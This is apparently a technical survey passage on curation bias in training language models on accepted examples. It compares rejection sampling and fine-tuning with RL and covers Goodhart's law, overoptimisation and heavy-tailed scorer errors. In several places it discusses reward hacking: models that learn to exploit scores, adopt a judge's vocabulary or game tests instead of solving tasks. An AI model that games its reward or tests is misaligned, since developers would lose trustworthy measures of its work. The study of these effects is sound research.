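# Curation Bias in Accepted-Example Training Data

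## Training on accepted examples and the case that it avoids reward hacking

Developers can change how a language model behaves by training it on accepted examples. They collect prompts and possible responses, keep the responses that a person, another model or a program judges good enough, and train the model to reproduce them. The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses during training and an algorithm adjusts it towards responses that score highly. RL is prone to reward hacking, where the model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. Some researchers argue that copying accepted examples avoids most or all of this problem. But preferences and mistakes in the judging still carry over into the data.

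### One prompt, from candidates to training

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes a weather-reporting model that answers questions by writing and running code. Its developers collect several candidates, which are responses not yet accepted or rejected, for a training question. The curator, which can be a person, a model or a program, is a program in this case. It accepts a candidate only if a verifier (a check on correctness) gives the answer full credit, the model called the tool that the question requires, the infrastructure did not fail, and the final answer is in the right format. A candidate can still pass if the model made a coding error and then repaired it. If more than two candidates for a question pass, the program keeps two, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The kept candidates and their questions form an accepted-example dataset. The 27-billion-parameter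 version of the model earned full credit and used the required tool on 55.0% of its tries, and the 4-billion-parameter version did so on 31.7%.

Most of that rule concerns correctness, but its tie-breaks favour short, direct work. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent, instead favours more tool use. After discarding low-reward runs, it keeps the run with the most tool use for each query, and then the runs with the most tool calls overall. Both preferences are defensible, and a model can learn either one. The acceptance rule is the criterion the curator actually applies, which may differ from the written guideline. Curation bias is a systematic difference between what the acceptance rule accepts and what the developer wanted.

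The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of a model to reproduce given responses. *Agent Q* (2024) gives the quantity that SFT minimises; for a set of $N$ accepted responses it comes to

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p\left(y_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns, $y_{i,t}$ the next piece of response $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ everything before it, prompt included. If the model gives that next piece a probability of 0.5, the piece adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds 0.11. Nothing in the formula records how good the response was. One that barely passed pulls on the model as hard as an excellent one of the same length, and rejected candidates do not pull at all.

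RL keeps the score in the training itself. In its best-known form for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict how much people would like a response and puts out a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out an objective that comes to

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

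$r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The model being trained generates the responses, so as it changes, the reward model also scores responses that nobody had seen when the developers built it. One pass of SFT, by contrast, uses a set of examples that the developers finalized before training began.

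### Who writes the candidates

People can write the accepted examples. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that set the early pattern for RLHF, began with roughly 10,000 examples, mostly human-written, by Lambert's account. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, and most of those came from other models. The reason is that collecting expert work by hand is labour-intensive and hard to scale, as *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, describes it.

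A stronger model can write the examples instead. *Marathoner* (2026) ran the large Chinese model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs and kept the attempts that passed every unit test. That left 40,820, about a quarter of the total if Kimi K3 tried each task once per program. *Marathoner* then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on successful attempts. The remaining source of examples is the filtered output of the model being trained, as with the weather model.

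How much curation helps seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the examples. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the developers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on 9,139 whole code repositories written by a stronger in-house model. Its score rose from 11.41 to 23.52 when a judge model picked the repositories, and to 21.61 when the developers picked at random from all those that had passed basic rule-based checks, so about ten of the twelve points were gained without the judge. Filtering mattered more in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), where GLM-4.6 was fine-tuned on 1,181 examples it had generated itself. It averaged 0.421 across a set of benchmarks with filtering and 0.205 without, and the unfiltered version did worse than the original model.

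The two experiments are not directly comparable, since even the random picks in the first had passed some checks. But the pattern is what one would expect, because a weaker model can learn from a stronger model's work even without selection, while a model learns little new by copying its own unselected work. With self-generated data, the curator's choices are therefore the source of most of what is new and most of what can go wrong.

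### Rejection sampling as a training method

Developers usually call this kind of filtering rejection sampling, a term from statistics. In the method that John von Neumann described in 1951, one draws samples from a distribution $p$ and accepts each with probability $q(x)/(Mp(x))$, where $M$ is a bound on the ratio $q/p$, so that the accepted samples follow a known target distribution $q$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that language-model papers often use the term for best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ does not start from a known target, so what it selects for depends on the scorer.

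STaR (Eric Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. ReST (Caglar Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023) filtered with a reward model. In RAFT, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) proposed sampling $K$ responses to each prompt, keeping the one that the reward model ranks highest, fine-tuning on those responses, and repeating the process. They wanted a more stable method than PPO, the standard RL algorithm of the time, which typically needed four models in memory at once.

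Small choices in how responses are selected change what the model is trained on. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives one example per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring responses overall takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored 0.6. Under that second rule, the training data loses prompts that the model handles poorly.

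Meta used this method to train *Llama 2* (2023), a widely used model. Its developers relied on rejection sampling alone for several versions of the chat model before adding PPO. They sampled only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on its selected responses, so models of every size learned from the same curator's choices.

By 2025 and 2026, filtered fine-tuning had become routine, and developers mostly combined it with RL. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents. According to Lambert, the developers of DeepSeek R1 sampled from a model near the end of a long RL run, filtered the results into about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on them and then ran more RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) does much the same between two RL stages, sampling four candidates per query and keeping about a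 million examples. *InfiX-V1* (2026) fine-tunes before RL, on data checked by rules, code execution and model graders. *CUA-Master* (2026) repeatedly fine-tunes on verified runs of a computer-use agent before starting RL.

Other recipes follow this pattern less closely. After RL, *K2-Horizon* (2026) fine-tunes three of its models on other models' attempts. It uses every attempt, right or wrong, in the main phase and replays the correct ones at the end. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still fine-tunes its specialist models before RL, but replaces the final mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns to match its teachers' predictions on them.

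RL has stayed in use partly because of its performance. *Agent Q* reported in 2024 that filtered fine-tuning tended to do worse than RL, particularly on reasoning. The gap may be smaller, though, as *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current model came close to GRPO, a common RL algorithm. Mixing the two methods complicates any claim about safety. In DeepSeek R1 and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, a model that has already been through RL writes the candidate examples. If that model learned to exploit the score during RL, the behaviour can appear in the candidates, and only the filter can keep it out of the next model's training data.

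### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the quality that developers want, such as a reward model's score or a pass on a set of tests. According to Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a practical sign that optimisation has gone too far is that the proxy rises while an independent measure of the task falls. Reward hacking can also leave the task measure unchanged. In one case Wahi describes, the prompt was revised without retraining the model. The new prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

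The general idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The more familiar version is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this later reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

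*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that selecting on a metric can fail to serve the goal behind it. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal $G(s)$ but can see only a metric $M(s)$, and permits every state $s$ with $M(s)\ge c$. If the regulator is a curator choosing training examples, this is an acceptance rule with cut-off $c$.

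Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If $M = G + \text{noise}$, choosing high values of $M$ also favors positive errors. Suppose a judge model grades essays, and its errors and the essays' true quality are normally distributed with the same variance. An essay that it grades two points above average is then, on expectation, one point above average in true quality. The accepted essays are better than the pool on average, but the difference in quality is smaller than the difference in grades.

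In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger as optimising so hard that one leaves the range of typical outputs. The rule in *EvolveSearch*, which favours runs with more tool calls, shows how this could happen in curation. Among ordinary runs, more tool calls may well mean more thorough research, but the runs with the most calls could include some where the agent got lost and happened to recover.

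Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the proxy and the goal does not follow. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that long answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A developer who notices this in the accepted set, and tells writers to produce at least 300 words, will get the words without the information. (That paper also applies the label to mere selection for length; Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for interventions.)

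Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. For example, a contractor who is paid per accepted example and learns that reviewers read only the opening paragraph has a reason to polish the opening and neglect the rest. In 2022, the *Scaling Laws* paper judged its models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, but warned that later models might be able to. The developers of *K2-Horizon* now audit their largest model's passing runs on a coding benchmark to check that it solved the tasks rather than gaming the tests.

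### Three premises of the case for safety

The argument that training on accepted examples avoids reward hacking has three premises: the training maximises no score, a curator judged every example good, and imitation keeps the model's outputs close to those examples.

Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *The best way to align an LLM*, makes the fullest argument for the premise about scores. Dearnaley argues that RL sets a learner against a rater, and that the learner will find any flaw in the ratings that is easier to exploit than the task is to do. Copying examples avoids this contest. If 99% of the training set is good and 1% bad, a capable model should behave well about 99% of the time, at least on prompts like those in the set. Dearnaley is writing mainly about pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of learning from general text, but extends the point to fine-tuning. However, the maximising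 may only have moved from the training algorithm to the curator who keeps the top-scoring candidates. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, express this concern mathematically. It matters in practice when developers decide how many candidates to draw and how few to keep.

Dong and colleagues stress that a curator judged every example good. Their method produces a set of texts that people can read, and they say that monitoring it helps to mitigate reward hacking. Dearnaley adds that an automatic filter has to work only on the data it is given, while a rater in online RL has to withstand whatever the learner produces. However, a curator can still accept bad examples. The curator in *RAFT* was itself a reward model, and it agreed with the human choice on 75.48% of held-out response pairs. An accepted candidate that is wrong or unwanted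 is a false positive. The number of false positives depends on who does the accepting, whether length and style sway the decision, and how well anyone checks correctness.

The mathematics of training supports the premise about staying close. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that learning only from positive examples pushes a model to stay near the source of its data, which also limits how much it can improve before developers must sample again. Dearnaley writes that "the distribution you train on is the distribution you get". For best-of-$n$, Wahi quotes a bound on how far the selected responses can diverge from the original model's. It is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for four candidates and 2.5 for thirty-two.

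Wahi does not take this as a guarantee, because a scorer's worst error may concern something the model already does often. In a small constructed example, the proxy overestimates more after a shift with a KL divergence of 0.013 than after one of 0.280. Moreover, the premise requires the trained model to stay close to behaviour that the curator checked, which is not quite the same as staying close to the original model. Developers find out whether it has done so when it receives prompts unlike those in the accepted set, and again when they use its outputs as the next round's candidates.

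## Deciding how hard to select

A developer building an accepted-example dataset must decide how many candidates to draw for each prompt and how many to keep. Drawing more or keeping fewer makes the selection stricter. Stricter selection makes the kept examples look better to the curator, but how much better they actually are depends on the curator's errors.

### Acceptance as an implicit reward

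Suppose a model produces candidate $y$ for some prompt with probability $p(y)$, and the curator accepts that candidate with probability $a(y)$. For a program with a fixed rule, $a(y)$ is 0 or 1. For a person or a judge model whose verdicts vary, it can be anything in between. The accepted candidates then follow the distribution

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p(y)\,a(y),$$

where $Z$ is the share of candidates that the curator accepts. With enough accepted examples, SFT minimises

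$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log \pi(y)\right]=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

$H(q)$, the entropy of the accepted examples, does not depend on the model $\pi$. The KL term is zero only when $\pi=q$, so training pulls the model towards $q$. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives the same result for a verifier that passes or fails each response. It adds that a real dataset is a finite sample from $q$, so a model can overfit the dataset.

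Suppose a model words 60% of its answers cautiously and 40% confidently. The guideline mentions only accuracy, and both kinds of answer are equally accurate, but the curator accepts half of the cautious ones and three quarters of the confident ones. The accepted answers of each kind then amount to 30% of all candidates, so the training data is split 50/50. Training on this data will make the model sound more confident, even though nobody decided that it should.

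RL would make the same change with a suitable reward. The KL-penalised objective used in RLHF is maximised when the model's new probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. Setting $r(y)=\beta\log a(y)$ gives exactly $q$. Curation therefore has the same effect as giving each response a reward of $\log a(y)$ with $\beta=1$, even if the curator never assigns a score. In the example, confident answers get a reward of −0.29 and cautious ones −0.69. Any feature that makes acceptance more likely is rewarded, whether or not the guideline mentions it.

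Acceptance can also change the mix of prompts, as in Lambert's example of keeping the highest-scoring responses overall. If the developer keeps every accepted candidate, each prompt appears in the data in proportion to its $Z$. In *Is it RL or Data?*, the starting model answered each of 100 counting problems 192 times, and a verifier kept the correct answers. Selecting only for correctness shifted the training data towards easy problems. The 34 hardest problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers, and five problems supplied none.

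### A lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective

Qin and Springenberg reach the link with RL by another route. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the candidates and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the curator accepts $y$ and 0 otherwise. RL researchers call this a sparse reward, since the only feedback is one verdict at the end. The RL objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\right],$$

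the chance that a response from the trained model would pass. The developer has samples only from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the next step rewrites $J$ as an average over those:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,R(y)\right].$$

This requires that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ could have produced anything that $\pi_\theta$ can. For any positive $x$, $x\ge 1+\log x$, with equality only at $x=1$. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities, and using the fact that $R$ is never negative, gives

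$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+C,$$

where $C$ collects the terms that do not depend on $\theta$. Rejected candidates have $R=0$ and vanish from the average. What remains is the log-probability of the accepted responses, which is the quantity that SFT maximises. So SFT on curated data pushes up a lower bound on the RL objective, with the curator's verdict as the reward.

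At the start of training, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the bound is exact. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the one that generated the data. An accepted response with ratio $x$ contributes a gap of $x-1-\log x$, which is 0.31 when training has doubled the response's probability and 6.7 when the probability has increased tenfold. Stricter selection also loosens the bound. If a fixed rule accepts a quarter of the candidates, a model that matches $q$ exactly will always pass, so $J=1$, but the bound guarantees only $0.25\,(1+\log 4)=0.60$. If the rule accepts one candidate in sixteen, the guarantee falls to 0.24.

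The looseness of the bound does little harm when the acceptance rule is fixed, because the model that maximises the bound also passes every time. It matters more when acceptance depends partly on chance. Qin and Springenberg give the example of an agent that chooses between two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. If the agent first tries both equally often, and a curator keeps only the tries that paid out, the accepted set has twice as many right pulls as left ones. After SFT on this set, the agent pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and earns an average of 5/6 of a payout per pull. RL would teach it to pull the right lever every time.

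SFT falls short of the best policy here, but stopping short can also limit damage. If the right lever earned reward only because of a flaw in the curator, a model trained with RL would end up pulling it every time, while a model trained with one round of SFT would pull it two thirds of the time. Qin and Springenberg also propose a modified SFT that gives more weight to accepted examples as the model comes to favour them. This tightens the bound and finds the best lever. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a model trained this way scored 66.7%, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same small dataset. A method that gets closer to RL's results presumably also exploits flaws in the curator more often.

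The idea is older than language-model fine-tuning. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes RL as alternating between finding good data and fitting the model to it by supervised learning. Finding good data means choosing the distribution $q$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}_q[\log R]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. The solution is proportional to $\pi(y)R(y)$, which is again the accepted distribution. A developer who filters candidates and then fine-tunes on the accepted ones has carried out each step once, with the filtering performing the maximisation.

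### What one round of selection cannot do

Selection still differs from RL. One round can only reweight responses the model already gives, since $q(y)=0$ wherever $p(y)=0$. In practice, the number of draws limits which responses can be selected. A trick the model produces once in 10,000 responses has a 0.6% chance of appearing among 64 candidates. In RL, a trick that succeeds once becomes more likely in the next batch, so even a rare exploit can become common.

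However, RL does not always enable a model to solve many new problems. *Is it RL or Data?* compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO on the counting task. Given 64 tries at each of 100 test problems, the starting model solved 98.0% of them at least once, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. On this task, GRPO made the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, which is still a kind of reweighting, but a much stronger one than filtered fine-tuning.

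Filtered fine-tuning also gets no gradient from rejected candidates. GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely. In the same study, both methods trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same problems with the same verifier. In the main comparison, GRPO reached 77.8% on test problems and filtered fine-tuning 66.9%. The starting model scored 67.3%, so filtered fine-tuning had not improved the model's preferred answers. GRPO also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points with two other sets of training problems.

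Fine-tuning on correct examples raised the accuracy of answers drawn at random from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, raised it to 60.3%. The gain from fine-tuning may have come mostly from the model learning to finish its answers in the right format, which the correct examples share.

Drawing new candidates from the updated model over three rounds recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. The rest may come from the rejected answers or from GRPO drawing new samples 300 times. The study does not separate the two explanations, and it covers one synthetic task and one small model.

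Best-of-$n$ can also move the distribution only so far, and the bound that Wahi quotes for it has a short derivation. Give each candidate a rank $u$, the share of the model's responses that score below it. If there are no ties, choosing the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of a response by $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ among the chosen responses is $-1/n$. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore

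$$\log n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties make the shift in the distribution smaller, so the formula is an upper bound in general. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, trace the bound through earlier work and note that it is tight only under some assumptions. The bound grows slowly, from 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 16 candidates to 5.9 at 1,000. A fixed cut-off is somewhat harsher than best-of-$n$. Keeping only the top sixteenth of all responses moves the distribution by $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats.

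RL has no comparable ceiling. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when RL ran without a KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ limit applies only to the data selected in a single round, because the fine-tuned model merely approximates that data and a later round starts from wherever the model has ended up.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

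Limiting the distance also limits the error, but only weakly. Wahi shows that selection can change the average gap between the curator's score and the true quality by at most $M\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, where $M$ is the width of the range of the curator's errors. If scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. In that case, the limit on the extra overestimate is 0.93 with three candidates. With four or more, the limit exceeds 1, the largest overestimate possible on that scale, so it no longer rules anything out.

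Which outputs the curator misjudges matters more. Wahi constructs a model with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. In one version, the curator gives its highest score to a worthless output that the model produces half the time. Choosing the higher-scored of two candidates moves the distribution by at most 0.19 nats, yet it cuts average true quality to 0.18. In the other version, the curator overrates two outputs that are rare and poor. Average true quality then rises to a peak of 0.68 with eight candidates and falls to 0.35 with 64.

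The right number of candidates depends on the curator. If a curator overrates something common, the developer should not use that curator for selection at all. Detecting this takes a separate measure of quality, because a limit on KL divergence won't reveal it.

### A worked example with normal errors

In the simplest useful case, the curator's errors are unrelated to quality. Let a candidate's true quality $V$ and the curator's error $X$ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The curator sees only the sum $S=V+X$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and keeps the candidate with the highest $S$ out of $n$.

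The best of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77. On the curator's scale, the selected candidate therefore looks $1.77\times\sqrt{2}=2.50$ better than average. To find how good it really is, one can use a formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives for independent normal errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of the apparent gain is real, and the selected candidate is 1.25 better than average. The other 1.25 is the curator's error, which selection favoured as strongly as quality. The KL bound is 1.84 nats.

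| Candidates | Looks better by | Is better by | KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

A less accurate curator accepts worse examples but gives them higher scores. If the scoring errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of 16 candidates scores 3.95 above average but is only 0.79 better than average. A high average score in an accepted set is therefore poor evidence that the set is good.

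In this example stricter selection never does harm. Each extra candidate adds a little true quality, although the returns diminish and the gap between appearance and reality widens. If quality starts to fall as selection gets stricter, as it does in several of the experiments below, the curator's errors cannot all be of this harmless kind. (Where an answer is simply right or wrong, drawing more candidates can also raise the share of false positives.)

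### Rare, large errors

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, so that extreme values are uncommon but never negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a rule that accepts any candidate for which $V+X$ is at least $t$. They assume that quality and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense, and that the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter. As the cut-off $t$ rises, the average quality of the accepted candidates then falls back to

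$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V],$$

the average of the whole pool. Nearly all of the highest scores come from extreme errors, and an extreme error tells the curator nothing about quality. If the errors are light-tailed enough, by contrast, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

A bug in the curator has a similar effect, though it isn't strictly a heavy tail. In the example with normal errors, suppose one candidate in a thousand, regardless of quality, triggers a bug that adds 10 points to its score. With 16 candidates the bug hardly matters, and the selected one is still about 1.2 better than average. With 64 it is about 1.6 better. With 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug, and if so, one that did will almost certainly be selected. The average gain falls to about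 1.0, which is less than with 16 candidates despite taking sixty times the work.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty used in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a model's scores are heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily close to zero. The second model only has to give slightly more probability to responses whose scores are far too high, so its responses need not be any better on average than the original's.

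A bounded score prevents this. A yes-or-no verdict is bounded, so even a badly overrated response counts as only one accepted example. This advantage of acceptance over raw scores depends on a lenient cut-off. A developer who keeps only the few highest-scoring candidates loses most of it, because the most overrated responses then make up a large share of the accepted examples.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two real curators, reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for strings that it would overrate found only modest scores, on strings that the chat model would almost never write. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed. However, their reassuring result also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they think the errors are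 not. They did not test judge models or programs. A test suite that one trick defeats completely may behave more like the curator with the bug.

One response is to select less sharply. Aminian and colleagues analyse a version of best-of-$n$ that picks among the $n$ candidates at random, favouring higher-scoring ones. In their experiments, this reduced overoptimisation, especially when the scorer was poor. Another response is to tune $n$. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that if the scorer usually ranks pairs correctly, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is as good as any method at winning pairwise comparisons against the original model's responses. If $n$ is too large, best-of-$n$ is still vulnerable to reward hacking. They propose a variant that penalises candidates the original model was unlikely to write, and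 prove that its performance does not decay as $n$ grows.

### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that true quality falls. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used a proxy to select responses and checked the gold reward of those responses.

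The proxy's own score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-$n$, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. By four times the KL divergence of the peak, the whole gain has gone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

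RL followed a curve of a different shape and used far more KL divergence to reach the same point. But when the gold reward was plotted against the proxy score, the two methods looked alike, and RL reached a slightly higher peak. On this evidence, selection exploits a flawed scorer about as much as RL does for the same rise in the proxy score. Best-of-$n$ is safer mainly because it takes a lot of compute to raise that score. The experiment did not fine-tune a model on the chosen responses, but a model trained to copy them would inherit much of the same error.

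Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer and larger models. The gold reward came from a model with 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000 and drew up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

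$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further selection has no more information about quality to use, and the developer risks overoptimising.

This gives a rough rule for how hard to select. Best-of-$n$ uses about $\log n-1$ nats, so the number of candidates can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Extra labels help slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula fitted the data closely ($R^2=0.992$), although a plain $\log M$ did almost as well (0.990). The trend also held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

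The rule can be trusted only within limits. The theory behind it assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which excludes heavy tails. Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of human judges, as the 2022 study did. They left studying human preferences and actually training a model to future work.

### Stricter filtering of web text

Developers have been selecting strictly for longer in pretraining, where they filter text from the web. They usually use a small classifier that estimates how closely a page resembles a collection known to be good. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their web crawl this way.

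*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) tested whether such strictness helps. Gao trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on text filtered by the same classifier at six levels of strictness. The most lenient level discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. Gao filtered more raw text at the stricter levels to keep every training set at 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of data could not explain the results. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks improved at first and then fell. On almost all the tasks, the most heavily filtered data did not give the best model.

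The classifier had learned to distinguish OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked by Reddit users, from the general web. Gao suspected that it was rejecting other kinds of good text, and used more classifiers to measure how much of the remaining text resembled books or medical abstracts. The share of book-like text held steady until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. A filter that selected for general quality should have raised both shares.

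Gao attributes the decline to regressional Goodhart, the effect of noise in the proxy. But independent normal noise would have made the gains level off, not reverse. The test for books and abstracts suggests a more specific cause, which this report calls curation bias. The classifier systematically preferred one kind of writing, and stricter filtering gave that preference more influence over the data. The best level of strictness also differed from task to task, and Gao did not expect the thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or datasets.

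Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering is needed when computing power is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from the web crawl and applied five standard filters, each of which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping, repeating the data as needed. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions.

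Deliberately adding junk to the training data did surprisingly little harm. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled, in some runs using several times as much shuffled text as original text. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better on most of these mixtures than on the original text alone, probably because even shuffled documents show which words occur together. Strings of random letters did not help in the same way, but the larger the model, the less they hurt.

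These results are compatible with Gao's. Gao held the size of the filtered set constant and so measured how a biased filter changes the mix of text. Because Mohri and colleagues held the raw pool constant, a strict filter also left the model with less text to learn from. As the pool grows, unfiltered text needs enormous amounts of computation to gain the advantage they found. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that this would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. Below that level, they still expect filtering to matter.

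The lesson for accepted-example datasets is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A large pretrained model can often use context to identify what kind of document it is processing, and so learn to predict junk without producing it elsewhere. One of the paper's measurements supports this explanation: adding shuffled documents gave no advantage on the first token of a document, where there is no context yet. In SFT, the model is supposed to learn how to answer by default, and good and bad responses can follow the same prompt, so it has no comparable way to set the bad ones apart.

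Mohri and colleagues also expect false statements that look like ordinary text to do lasting damage, since a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They briefly checked the web crawl and found few such statements on the subjects they examined. An accepted-example dataset may contain a higher proportion of them, because a careless curator lets plausible falsehoods through.

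There is less direct evidence on strictness in fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* tested one form of it by keeping only the 73 training problems that the starting model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The paper had predicted that this would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but the fine-tuned model scored 2.7 points lower than with all 100 problems. That difference is close to the variation from rerunning the same evaluation on a different machine, so the stricter selection did not help but may not have hurt either.

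## Choosing who accepts the examples

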